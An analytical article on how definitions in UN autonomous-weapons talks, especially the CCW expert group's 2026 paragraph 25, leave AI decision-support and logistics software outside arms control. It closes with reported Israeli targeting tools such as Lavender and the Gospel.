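# How definitions in AI arms control decide which military AI is left unregulated

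## What a definition does in an arms control rule

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, stockpile or use. Their agreements range from treaties with inspectors to political pledges with no legal force. Written agreements have to state what they cover, usually in a definition near the start. Governments argue so long over these definitions because every later prohibition or duty applies only to things that fit them. In August 2026 a UN expert group was finishing a draft text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members negotiate by consensus. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged the group not to narrow its working definition, because all the later provisions depend on it.

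Rules on AI have mostly named a few particular things. The best known is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Other rules name computer chips above a set performance level, or AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Armed forces use AI for many other tasks, such as proposing targets to officers, forecasting troop movements, routing supplies and predicting when an engine will need repair. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, observes that autonomous weapons nonetheless remain at the centre of the debate among scholars and governments.

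Whether a definition in a given instrument leaves the rest of military AI without rules depends on what the drafters defined, what fell outside and why, and whether some other law applied anyway. The last point is easy to overlook. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs an attack whatever technology the attacker uses, so a targeting program that no weapons treaty mentions can still contribute to an unlawful attack.

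### Four kinds of definition

A feature-based definition covers anything with specified technical properties. One protocol to the CCW, for example, prohibits weapons that leave fragments in the body which X-rays cannot detect. A threshold attaches a number to a property, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For AI, the threshold is usually set on a chip's performance or a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Thresholds are easy to apply, but they become outdated. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run, and a threshold on training compute would miss those gains.

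A function-based definition covers anything that performs a given task, however it is built. The US Department of Defense, for example, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from its operator. This definition doesn't require AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that it covers landmines and missile interceptors, which have existed for decades, and on a loose reading even a propaganda chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts messages at them. They also object to the word "can" because, read strictly, it would exclude a weapon that is temporarily broken. They still favor a similar definition as a base, with terms added to suit each rule, because more demanding definitions exclude too much.

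A purpose test covers an item according to what someone intends it for. The ban on blinding lasers applies to lasers intended to blind people permanently, so armies may keep "dazzlers", which blind for a short time. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think rules on new technologies are more likely to last if they focus on intent, since states seldom predict the technical details correctly. But it is hard to settle whose intention counts, and when. Lundgren and Wood criticize a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires, among other things, that an autonomous weapon be "deployed with the purpose of exerting kinetic force". Under that definition, an armed drone on a reconnaissance flight would not be an autonomous weapon, but it would become one in mid-air if its controllers switched it to strike mode.

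Governments can also choose a definition because it supports the conclusion they want. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry made the definition so narrow in order to be able to say this. They infer this from the wording, but the inference is reasonable. The ministry loosened the definition in 2022 but still denied having armed autonomous aircraft.

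### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military term for the steps armed forces take to choose and attack targets. Military doctrines divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several doctrines into four phases, which in practice can overlap or run backwards. The report compares autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, software that filters information, makes forecasts, or recommends actions to a human who then decides.

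| Phase | What people do | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overarching goals | Set the aims of the targeting effort | No role | Little direct use as of 2025; wargaming software may shape the aims indirectly |
| 2. Target identification | Find targets, list them, choose the means of attack | No role | Nominate and rank targets, suggest munitions, estimate harm to civilians |
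| 3. Mission execution | Locate the target and attack it | Identify, select and engage the target | Track the target, compare courses of action, show which weapons are available |
| 4. Assessment | Judge whether the attack worked | No role | Help estimate the damage |

So an autonomous weapon operates in a single phase, while decision support can be used in all of them. They also differ in what the person decides. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for instance by choosing a type of target, and the machine applies that decision to a particular object. With decision support, a person makes the particular decision after seeing the software's output. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on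 it.

That human step keeps decision support outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, but it can involve little judgement. People tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (automation bias), and faster targeting leaves them less time to object. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation has in effect turned the software into an autonomous weapon. Sometimes the difference is only a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. A definition that classifies equipment as either decision support or an autonomous weapon is hard to apply to a Patriot battery, which can operate as either.

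Blanchard and Bruun count logistics software, such as supply-chain and maintenance programs, as decision support, but set it aside because they are studying targeting, which they treat as the high-risk use. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) put logistics in its own category, separate from decision support, weapons and office administration. They argue against regulating "AI" as such because different types of system raise such different problems. Under either classification, expanding a rule on autonomous weapons to include all AI in targeting would cover software that recommends targets but not software that orders spare parts. Logistics and targeting can overlap, however, as when a program tells an officer in phase 3 which missiles are in stock.

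### How a system ends up outside a rule

Sometimes a technology is unregulated because the rule's wording never covered it. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but did not think of canisters, which Germany used to release gas early in the First World War. Similarly, a rule on weapons that act without human intervention does not cover a program that recommends targets, because a human intervenes.

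Sometimes a developer redesigns the system, or the way of making it, to stay outside the definition. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. He lists among its weaknesses that a developer could split a run across several firms or countries. More efficient training methods could also let a developer build the kind of model the agreement was meant to cover while staying below the threshold. If the definition is based on function, a developer could add a confirmation button and give the operator a few seconds to press it, so that the weapon no longer engages without intervention.

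Negotiators can also exclude something deliberately. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground tests. Several AI laws contain a military exclusion, a clause that exempts defence or national-security uses.

Finally, a rule may cover a system but require nothing of it. Blanchard and Bruun expect something close to this if states address decision support only through broad statements on military AI. The statements would apply to decision support but would not include detailed measures against its particular risks.

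The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Better drafting would have closed the gap at The Hague, and it can make it harder to redesign a system to avoid a rule. It would not remove an exclusion that governments insisted on. A wider definition would not help a declaration that already covers all military AI but imposes no duty.

### Why drafters choose narrow targets

A broad definition would avoid some of these gaps, but negotiators rarely write one. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions, to find out why. A narrow ban takes less away from armies, so they agree to it more readily. The ban on blinding lasers has held partly because a dazzler achieves much the same effect on the battlefield. With a narrow ban, each side also knows what to expect of the other. Soldiers and governments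 can recognise a line such as "no gas" in the middle of a war. The early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bombers allowed some uses and forbade others, and they broke down once the fighting made them hard to follow.

The bans that worked therefore covered narrow categories of weapons, and most banned them completely. Where governments needed exceptions, as with landmines and cluster munitions, the drafters kept the prohibition in the main text absolute and wrote the exceptions into the definition of the weapon. Anyone who reads only the prohibition will think the treaty covers more than it does.

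A rule of "no AI" would be unclear about what it prohibits. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left open whether a civilian railway could carry troops. They expect many military uses of AI to be ones like predictive maintenance and image processing, which make an army more effective without being weapons, and they doubt that states could agree where to draw a line among these uses. Their history is weaker evidence for narrow wording than it may seem, though. By their own account, a weapon's military value matters more than anything else, and many of the successful bans concern weapons that were not very useful, so those bans may have succeeded because the weapons were unimportant rather than because the definitions were clear.

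The need to check compliance also shapes definitions, and it can make them broader or narrower. A "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one, and a state could change the software after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people might do better to ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run, because outsiders can see the drones but not their code. Verification problems helped narrow the 1963 test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They had other differences too, and they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking.

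### Telling military from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have developed a theory of this checking problem. Arms control needs enough information to detect violations without giving away too much else. Nearly every technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, so they distinguish technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, a state needs closer inspection to catch cheating, but if the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

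Arms control can become easier when military and civilian versions of a technology become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles then shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and looked nothing like space launchers. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

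Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, and states let inspectors into power plants because a reactor reveals little about the rest of an army. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections. Arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in civilian and military use and is also widely embedded. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and put anti-satellite weapons there, after repeated failures to negotiate limits on them. They expect military AI to belong there too, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of trying to limit the capability itself.

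Computing power may be an exception. Daley places it between the easy and the hard cases. A large training cluster has thousands of chips and uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find it. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs, and an inspector who measures one of these uses learns about the others. That helps explain why proposals for verifiable limits on AI so often focus on chips and training compute as proxies for what a military might do with them.

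Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies. They excluded technologies that perform only support or logistics functions, reasoning that states gain little from mutual restraint in them. They used this assumption to set the study's scope and did not test it. If the assumption is right, a simpler explanation than narrow drafting for the lack of an arms control treaty on supply software is that hardly any government has wanted one.

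## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Because its members decide by consensus, a single state can block any text. In 2013 they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2023 they gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

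The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts, known as the rolling text, during the talks. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its paragraph 25 contains the working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Delegates call it a "characterization", to make clear that it does not commit them to a legal definition.

Other paragraphs set conditions on any weapon that fits the characterization. Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), armed forces could not use such a weapon if they were unable to anticipate and limit its effects. They should restrict where it operates and for how long, and make sure that they can deactivate it or that it deactivates itself. States should review its legality before deploying it and take measures against automation bias. The measure on automation bias is oddly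 placed, because the bias does most harm when a person is supposed to check a machine's recommendation, and the software that produces such recommendations is mostly outside the characterization.

These conditions don't apply to a weapon outside the characterization, but international humanitarian law still does. France made this point on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, and the Chair agreed, according to an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

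### Two years of redrafting

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) follows the wording through the drafts up to June 2026. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, analysed the final version in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

| Text | How the parts belong together | What the system does | Other wording |
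|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | Not yet described as a combination | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | |
| 8 November 2024 | "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" | |
| 12 May 2025 | Combination of weapons and technological components | "can select and engage a target" | Defines "lethal" as the capacity to cause death |
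| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | A weapon stays covered even if its users can use it without killing |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | Leaves out a weapon when people determine the specific target |
| 4 September 2026 | Components "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Mentions loss of life in the opening sentence |

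Paragraph 25 covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention" by a human operator, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

The most important change for decision-support systems was the early deletion of a clause, in 2024. The August draft covered a system that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks". A program that nominates targets supports their identification and selection, so a government could have argued that the characterization included it. Other governments would have answered that the text was about weapon systems and that a program is not a weapon. The November draft omitted the clause, and no later characterization restored it. Sari records the deletion but gives no reason for it.

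### Identifying, selecting and engaging

The three verbs go back to an ICRC proposal. Modern weapons automate many functions, such as navigation and self-diagnosis, that raise no particular legal or ethical concern, so in 2014 the ICRC suggested concentrating on the "critical functions" that do raise such concerns. By 2015 it had reduced these to selecting and attacking targets, and it counted detecting, identifying and tracking a target as parts of selecting it. In 2019 the expert group instead agreed on three functions joined by "or": identification, selection or engagement.

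The characterization covers fewer weapons if it joins the functions with "and", because a weapon then has to perform all of them by itself, rather than just one as with "or". The November 2024 draft was a compromise, under which a weapon had to engage targets by itself and also either identify or select them. In early 2025 delegations were still divided over the wording. Some wanted a plain "and", because they feared regulating weapons that armies already use lawfully. Others thought "and/or" was essential to prevent loopholes.

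In May 2025 the Chair tried to end the argument by deleting "identify", reasoning that a system normally has to identify a target before it can select it. Many delegations liked the shorter version. Others objected that identification and selection are separate steps in targeting, and that merging them made it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from systems the group was not discussing. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify", reversing its 2015 position, and defining it to mean that the system scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a stored target profile. The December draft restored the word but left out the definition.

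Nobody has settled what identifying a target means. Sari finds at least five senses in the group's debates: noticing an object, confirming that it is the target the crew intended, matching it to a profile, writing that profile in advance, and judging that the target is lawful. People always do some of this work, if only by writing the profile, so a government might claim that its weapon doesn't identify targets "without intervention". The December draft blocked that argument with a subparagraph under which a weapon remains covered even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

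The confirmation-button loophole remains, because a weapon must perform all three functions by itself to meet the definition, and an officer's approval takes one of them away. Sari considers this a valid concern but doesn't think "and/or" would help, because the June draft leaves out weapons that only engage targets people have selected. He would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and ask which tasks people perform before activating the weapon and which they leave to it. He thinks this would also deal with nominal approval, but it is hard to see how while the words "without intervention" stay in the text, since an officer who presses a button without thinking has still intervened.

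### Which components count

A modern weapon may depend on a radar in one vehicle, a computer in another and a launcher some distance away. The word "integrated" raised the question of how closely such parts had to be connected. Mexico defended "functionally integrated" because the phrase showed that the parts need not be in the same place. Sari read the phrase as also setting a limit, since it included only components that the weapon needed to work.

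The United Kingdom complained that the phrase had no generally understood meaning. On 31 August the Chair replaced it with "operate together", saying that this "ultimately conveys the same meaning" in simpler language. Brazil and Pakistan accepted the change on the understanding that it still covered a system whose parts are in separate places. The United Arab Emirates thought the new wording was less precise and possibly broader. India asked for "their technological components", to make clear that the components belong to the weapons.

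Australia was the only delegation that afternoon to mention decision-support systems. It understood that the text was not meant to "capture decision support systems that provide information" to an autonomous weapon, and it was open to making this clearer. The adopted sentence contains no such clarification.

### Capability or purpose

Every draft since August 2024 has described what a weapon *can* do. India proposed describing what it is "designed to" do instead. China wanted the draft to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", because it feared the draft would also cover equipment that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances.

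The Chair rejected a design test because armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one. His example was the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely effective against tanks. Ireland and Mexico also opposed a design test because it would exclude too much.

The Chair's redraft on 31 August briefly weakened the reference to capability by describing components that "operate together to identify, select and engage a target". Ireland noted that "to" could refer to the designer's intention, and India liked the wording because it lay between "can" and "designed to". The United Kingdom, Russia, the United States and Pakistan, which disagreed on most other points, all asked for "can" to return, and the adopted text uses "is capable of".

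### Loss of life

The group's mandate covers "lethal" weapons, and delegations have argued for years over which weapons that word should exclude. International humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death and has no definition of lethality. The Chair defined the word in the May 2025 draft and dropped the definition that September. By December the draft had a subparagraph B, under which a weapon is not excluded just because it can also be used to injure people or damage objects.

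Several delegations still wanted the opening sentence to mention death. On 31 August the Chair inserted "with lethal force", which the United States and South Korea supported, and said there would be no consensus without it. Panama asked whether the text would now exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing. Brazil suggested "physical force", and Switzerland would have accepted "force" alone. Russia also disliked "lethal force", which international law does not define, but it proposed "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact" instead.

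The Chair was reluctant to use wording that describes a result, because nobody knows until after an attack whether anyone has died. Pakistan also said it would find wording about consequences hard to support. Four days later the group nevertheless adopted "in a way that results in loss of life", which describes a result. It is closest to Russia's wording among those delegations had discussed on the earlier afternoon.

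The phrase probably excludes less than its opponents feared. Because it follows "capable of", it most naturally means that the weapon must be able to kill, but need not kill anyone in a particular attack. A system that can disable equipment but cannot kill anyone would fall outside the definition.

### Weapons that armies already have

Many missiles are "fire-and-forget", meaning they home in on a target without guidance after launch. At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the December draft was wide enough to include them. That week the Chair added an exclusion to subparagraph A, and the exclusion reached its later form in June. It exempts a weapon when the people planning or conducting an attack have themselves determined the "specific target or group of targets", so it exempts a missile that only has to reach a target they have already chosen. Mines and booby-traps are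 a separate matter because an existing CCW protocol regulates them.

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. An officer's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels or waits, and the June wording did not account for this. Brazil proposed a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The Chair then added "and the moment of engagement", with dormant weapons in mind. Under this wording, a weapon would be excluded only if people had determined both its target and the time of the strike.

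Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text because it would cover more weapons, and Turkey opposed it for much the same reason. For example, a person may choose the target of a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area before it attacks, while the drone itself determines when to dive. Singapore and India added that nobody can know in advance exactly when a missile will reach a moving target. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". The Chair was still considering both when the meeting closed.

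Delegations disagreed as much about the word "group". Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" because, with that word order, a person has to have chosen every target in the group. A "specific group of targets" could be a category, such as all the tanks in a valley, from which the weapon selects targets itself. Panama, Colombia and the ICRC also preferred Bangladesh's wording, and Mexico wanted to delete "group of". The Chair kept "specific group of targets", arguing that "group" would be superfluous if each target had to be specific. That is correct, but it suggests that his wording allows groups whose members nobody has chosen individually. On a loose reading, the exclusion could then exempt the weapons that search for targets by themselves, which are the main reason for the talks.

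Czechia raised a related concern. It did not want the text to automatically cover air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from rockets, because these have to react faster than people can.

The ICRC would handle existing weapons differently, with a wide characterization of autonomous weapons and strict bans on some of them. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit would protect, for example, a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed. The bus is a lawful target only while they are using it, and an autonomous weapon might strike after they have given it back. Earlier drafts included this limit, but the draft report of July 2026 did not. The ICRC's combination seems more workable than relying on the definition alone, because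 armies could keep their missile defences without pretending that these are not autonomous.

### Paragraph 25 applied to four systems

The table applies the opening sentence of paragraph 25 as the group adopted it, and the June wording of the exclusion. The loitering munition is modelled on the Israeli Harpy, which flies to an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile signals and attacks the source of any match without an operator's approval. The Patriot air-defence system appears twice, in auto-fire mode and in manual mode, where an operator decides on each shot.

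| Element | Loitering munition hunting radars | Patriot in auto-fire mode | Patriot in manual mode | Program that lists targets for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon and components operating together | Yes | Yes | Yes | No weapon |
| Identifying and selecting | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a proposal to the operator | Yes, as a proposal to an officer |
| Engaging | Yes | Yes | After the operator decides | No |
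| Capable of causing loss of life | Yes, the radar's crew | Yes, the crew of an aircraft | Yes, the crew of an aircraft | Not by itself |
| Without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Not in this mode, but the equipment is capable of it | No |
| People determined the specific target | No, only the type | No | Yes, if approval counts | Yes, if approval counts |
| Result | Covered | Covered | Unclear, probably outside | Outside |
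| Deciding word | "specific" | "capable" | "determine" | "engaging" |

The loitering munition is covered because its users choose only a type of target, and the munition selects the particular radar. If they had located one radar and sent the same munition to destroy it, they would have determined the specific target, and the exclusion would apply. The disputed words about timing would have kept the munition covered even then, because it would still determine when to dive. An order to destroy "the radars of that air-defence regiment" is harder to classify, because whether this is a specific group or just a category depends on how much the officers know about each radar.

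The adopted wording covers the Patriot in auto-fire mode because the system is "capable" of shooting down an aircraft with a crew. China's proposal would probably have left it out, since it was designed mainly to stop missiles and aircraft rather than to kill people. Soldiers supervise the battery and can stop it, but it is still covered because watching is not intervening in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither the opening sentence nor the June exclusion makes a general exception for defensive weapons. The December draft did leave room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, and air defence is an obvious candidate.

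Manual mode is harder to classify because the equipment is the same. The battery can still fire without intervention if the crew changes the setting, so on a literal reading the opening sentence covers it in both modes. The exclusion may remove it when an operator decides on each shot, depending on whether someone who accepts the computer's choice of target has "determined" it. The drafters didn't specify how much thought determining requires. Manual mode is probably best read as outside the definition, because Czechia and others wanted the test to depend on what people and machines each do in a given operation. But that reading also excludes a battery whose operator approves every target within seconds.

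The target-listing program falls outside the characterization because it contains no weapon and does not engage targets. Reported systems of this kind, such as Israel's Habsora, pass their output to people, which Sari treats as part of what makes them decision-support systems. The program would still fall outside the characterization if it worked very fast, produced thousands of names and had a high error rate. IHL still governs the attack that follows, but the conditions on testing, predictability and automation bias would not apply to the program. Only the August 2024 wording on supporting the three tasks gave a government much basis for arguing that they should.

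### Could networked sensors and software be covered?

Sari reads the final text more broadly, arguing in his EJIL: Talk! post that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", whatever the Chair intended. In his example, a missile cannot fire without its launcher, while a military weather station may send data to the missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data. "Functionally integrated" covered the launcher but not the weather station, whereas both arguably operate together with the missile.

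The difference matters more in a network. One sensor may detect an object, a program elsewhere may analyse the data, and the best-placed weapon may attack. A minute later, a different sensor and weapon may do the same jobs. On Sari's reading, the autonomous weapon system is then whatever combination happens to form, and nobody can fully list its parts beforehand. He adds that "capable" broadens the text further, because sensors and software might count merely because of what they could contribute. States might then have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal check of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. He thinks it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

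But the Chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, which Australia had just described as not aimed at decision-support systems. Sari has a good reply, which is that new wording can change the meaning even when the person who introduced it says otherwise. Lawyers interpreting a treaty start with its text and use statements from the negotiations mainly to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. Paragraph 25 is not yet treaty law, but negotiators may copy it into a treaty.

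The wording supports only part of Sari's argument. In the phrase "that is capable of", the singular verb refers to the combination, not its components. The whole combination has to be able to identify, select and engage, so a camera or an analysis program does not become an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute to an attack. Capability is also less new than the post may suggest, since the drafts had said "can" for two years. The looser connection between the parts is new, and on that point Sari seems right. If a drone attacks without human intervention using data from a distant sensor and a program in a headquarters, it is hard to explain why the sensor and the program are not operating together with it.

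This would cover some analysis software, but only software connected to a weapon that can act on its output. It wouldn't cover a program that sends its output to an officer who then orders an air strike, because a person intervenes. Some networks fall in between because they can run automatically from sensor to weapon, but commanders choose to keep a person involved. They raise the same problem as a Patriot in manual mode, on a larger scale. A government that wants to keep such a network outside the rules could point to the person's approval, and others could reply that the network is still "capable" of running without it.

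Even on Sari's reading, no draft would cover most logistics software. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts may help an army fight, but it does not operate together with a weapon to find and attack a target. A program that sends an autonomous battery data on which interceptors it has left is closer to being covered.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Support for negotiations had grown by then. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) came from 39 treaty members, including France, Germany and Pakistan. By August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states, 66 of them treaty members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's text. During the conference,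 the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

A dispute over the rights of observers held up proceedings on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors about closed meetings, so his account of motives deserves some caution, though the changes of wording are more concrete.

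Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage suggested that the new text would mostly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday, the phrase "framework protocol" appeared, which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework.

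At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The members gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

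Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots criticized the mandate as diluted and said it delays bans on weapons aimed at people.

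The November decision did not settle the disputes over scope. Paragraph 25 remains a working description, and any state that finds it too wide can withhold consent until the others narrow it. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than any change to the description. If the instrument contains only voluntary measures, a Patriot in auto-fire mode could fully meet the description and its owner would still have no new legal duty.

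The group's mandate, as well as the definition, limits what it can do about decision-support systems. The group is to work on lethal autonomous weapons for two more years, and rules for software that advises people would require a broad reading of that subject or a different forum. Reacting to the result, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, referred to "AI in the targeting cycle" along with autonomous weapons. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look beyond the CCW to other forums, where some are already discussing military AI more broadly.

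## AI that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran

Paragraph 25 leaves out programs that list targets for a person to approve, and armed forces have relied heavily on such programs in two recent wars. Israel used several in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and the United States used one in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Most public details of the Gaza systems come from unnamed Israeli officers who spoke to journalists, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. There is less evidence on Iran, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into a strike that hit a school on the first day of the war.

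### What the Israeli systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements. The software reportedly turns this material into locations for brigades and divisions to strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the Israeli tools using official statements, press reports, interviews and data the military had posted online, apparently by mistake. It cites Israeli officers who said publicly that such tools produce as many targets in days as once took a year. The Gospel reportedly lists tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock civilians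 into turning against Hamas.

Lavender reportedly scores most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and officers choose the score above which a person becomes a proposed target. Human Rights Watch bases its technical account of Lavender partly on a February 2023 talk by the officer in charge of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

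That tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method for when analysts can identify some members of a group but cannot be certain who is not a member. They label the people they already suspect and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm learns which traits the suspects share and looks for those traits in the rest of the population. Its score measures how closely a person resembles the existing suspects. If analysts were wrong about some suspects, the algorithm will also find people who resemble those wrongly suspected.

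A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, gives some idea of the traits Lavender might use. It describes a similar "target machine" and mentions sharing a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Frequent changes of address might be a useful clue in peacetime, but they would have applied to a large part of the population after Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on 13 October 2023. It isn't public whether Lavender uses this trait, or whether its developers adjusted for the displacement.

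Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people the military has already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. People in a war zone change phones, and location data from cell towers is imprecise, so tracking errors can misdirect a strike even if Lavender classified the person correctly.

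Another Israeli tool estimates how many civilians remain in each of 620 blocks of Gaza, using the locations of more than a million phones. It doesn't recommend targets, but officers told journalists that its map informed what they could do in an area and which weapons they would use. Phones stop transmitting when the electricity fails, so a crowded block might look empty. Data that the military published by mistake, possibly from this tool, included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. An error in the estimate could make a strike seem acceptable when it wasn't.

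### How closely people checked

Most of the figures on Lavender come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call released in April 2024. The investigation found that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, Democracy Now! reported in an interview with Abraham. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that the source personally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing. The source used that time to check that the target was male, which can't catch a man whom the system has wrongly marked. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) recounts that operators treated a woman's name as a system error because the armed groups had no known female operatives.

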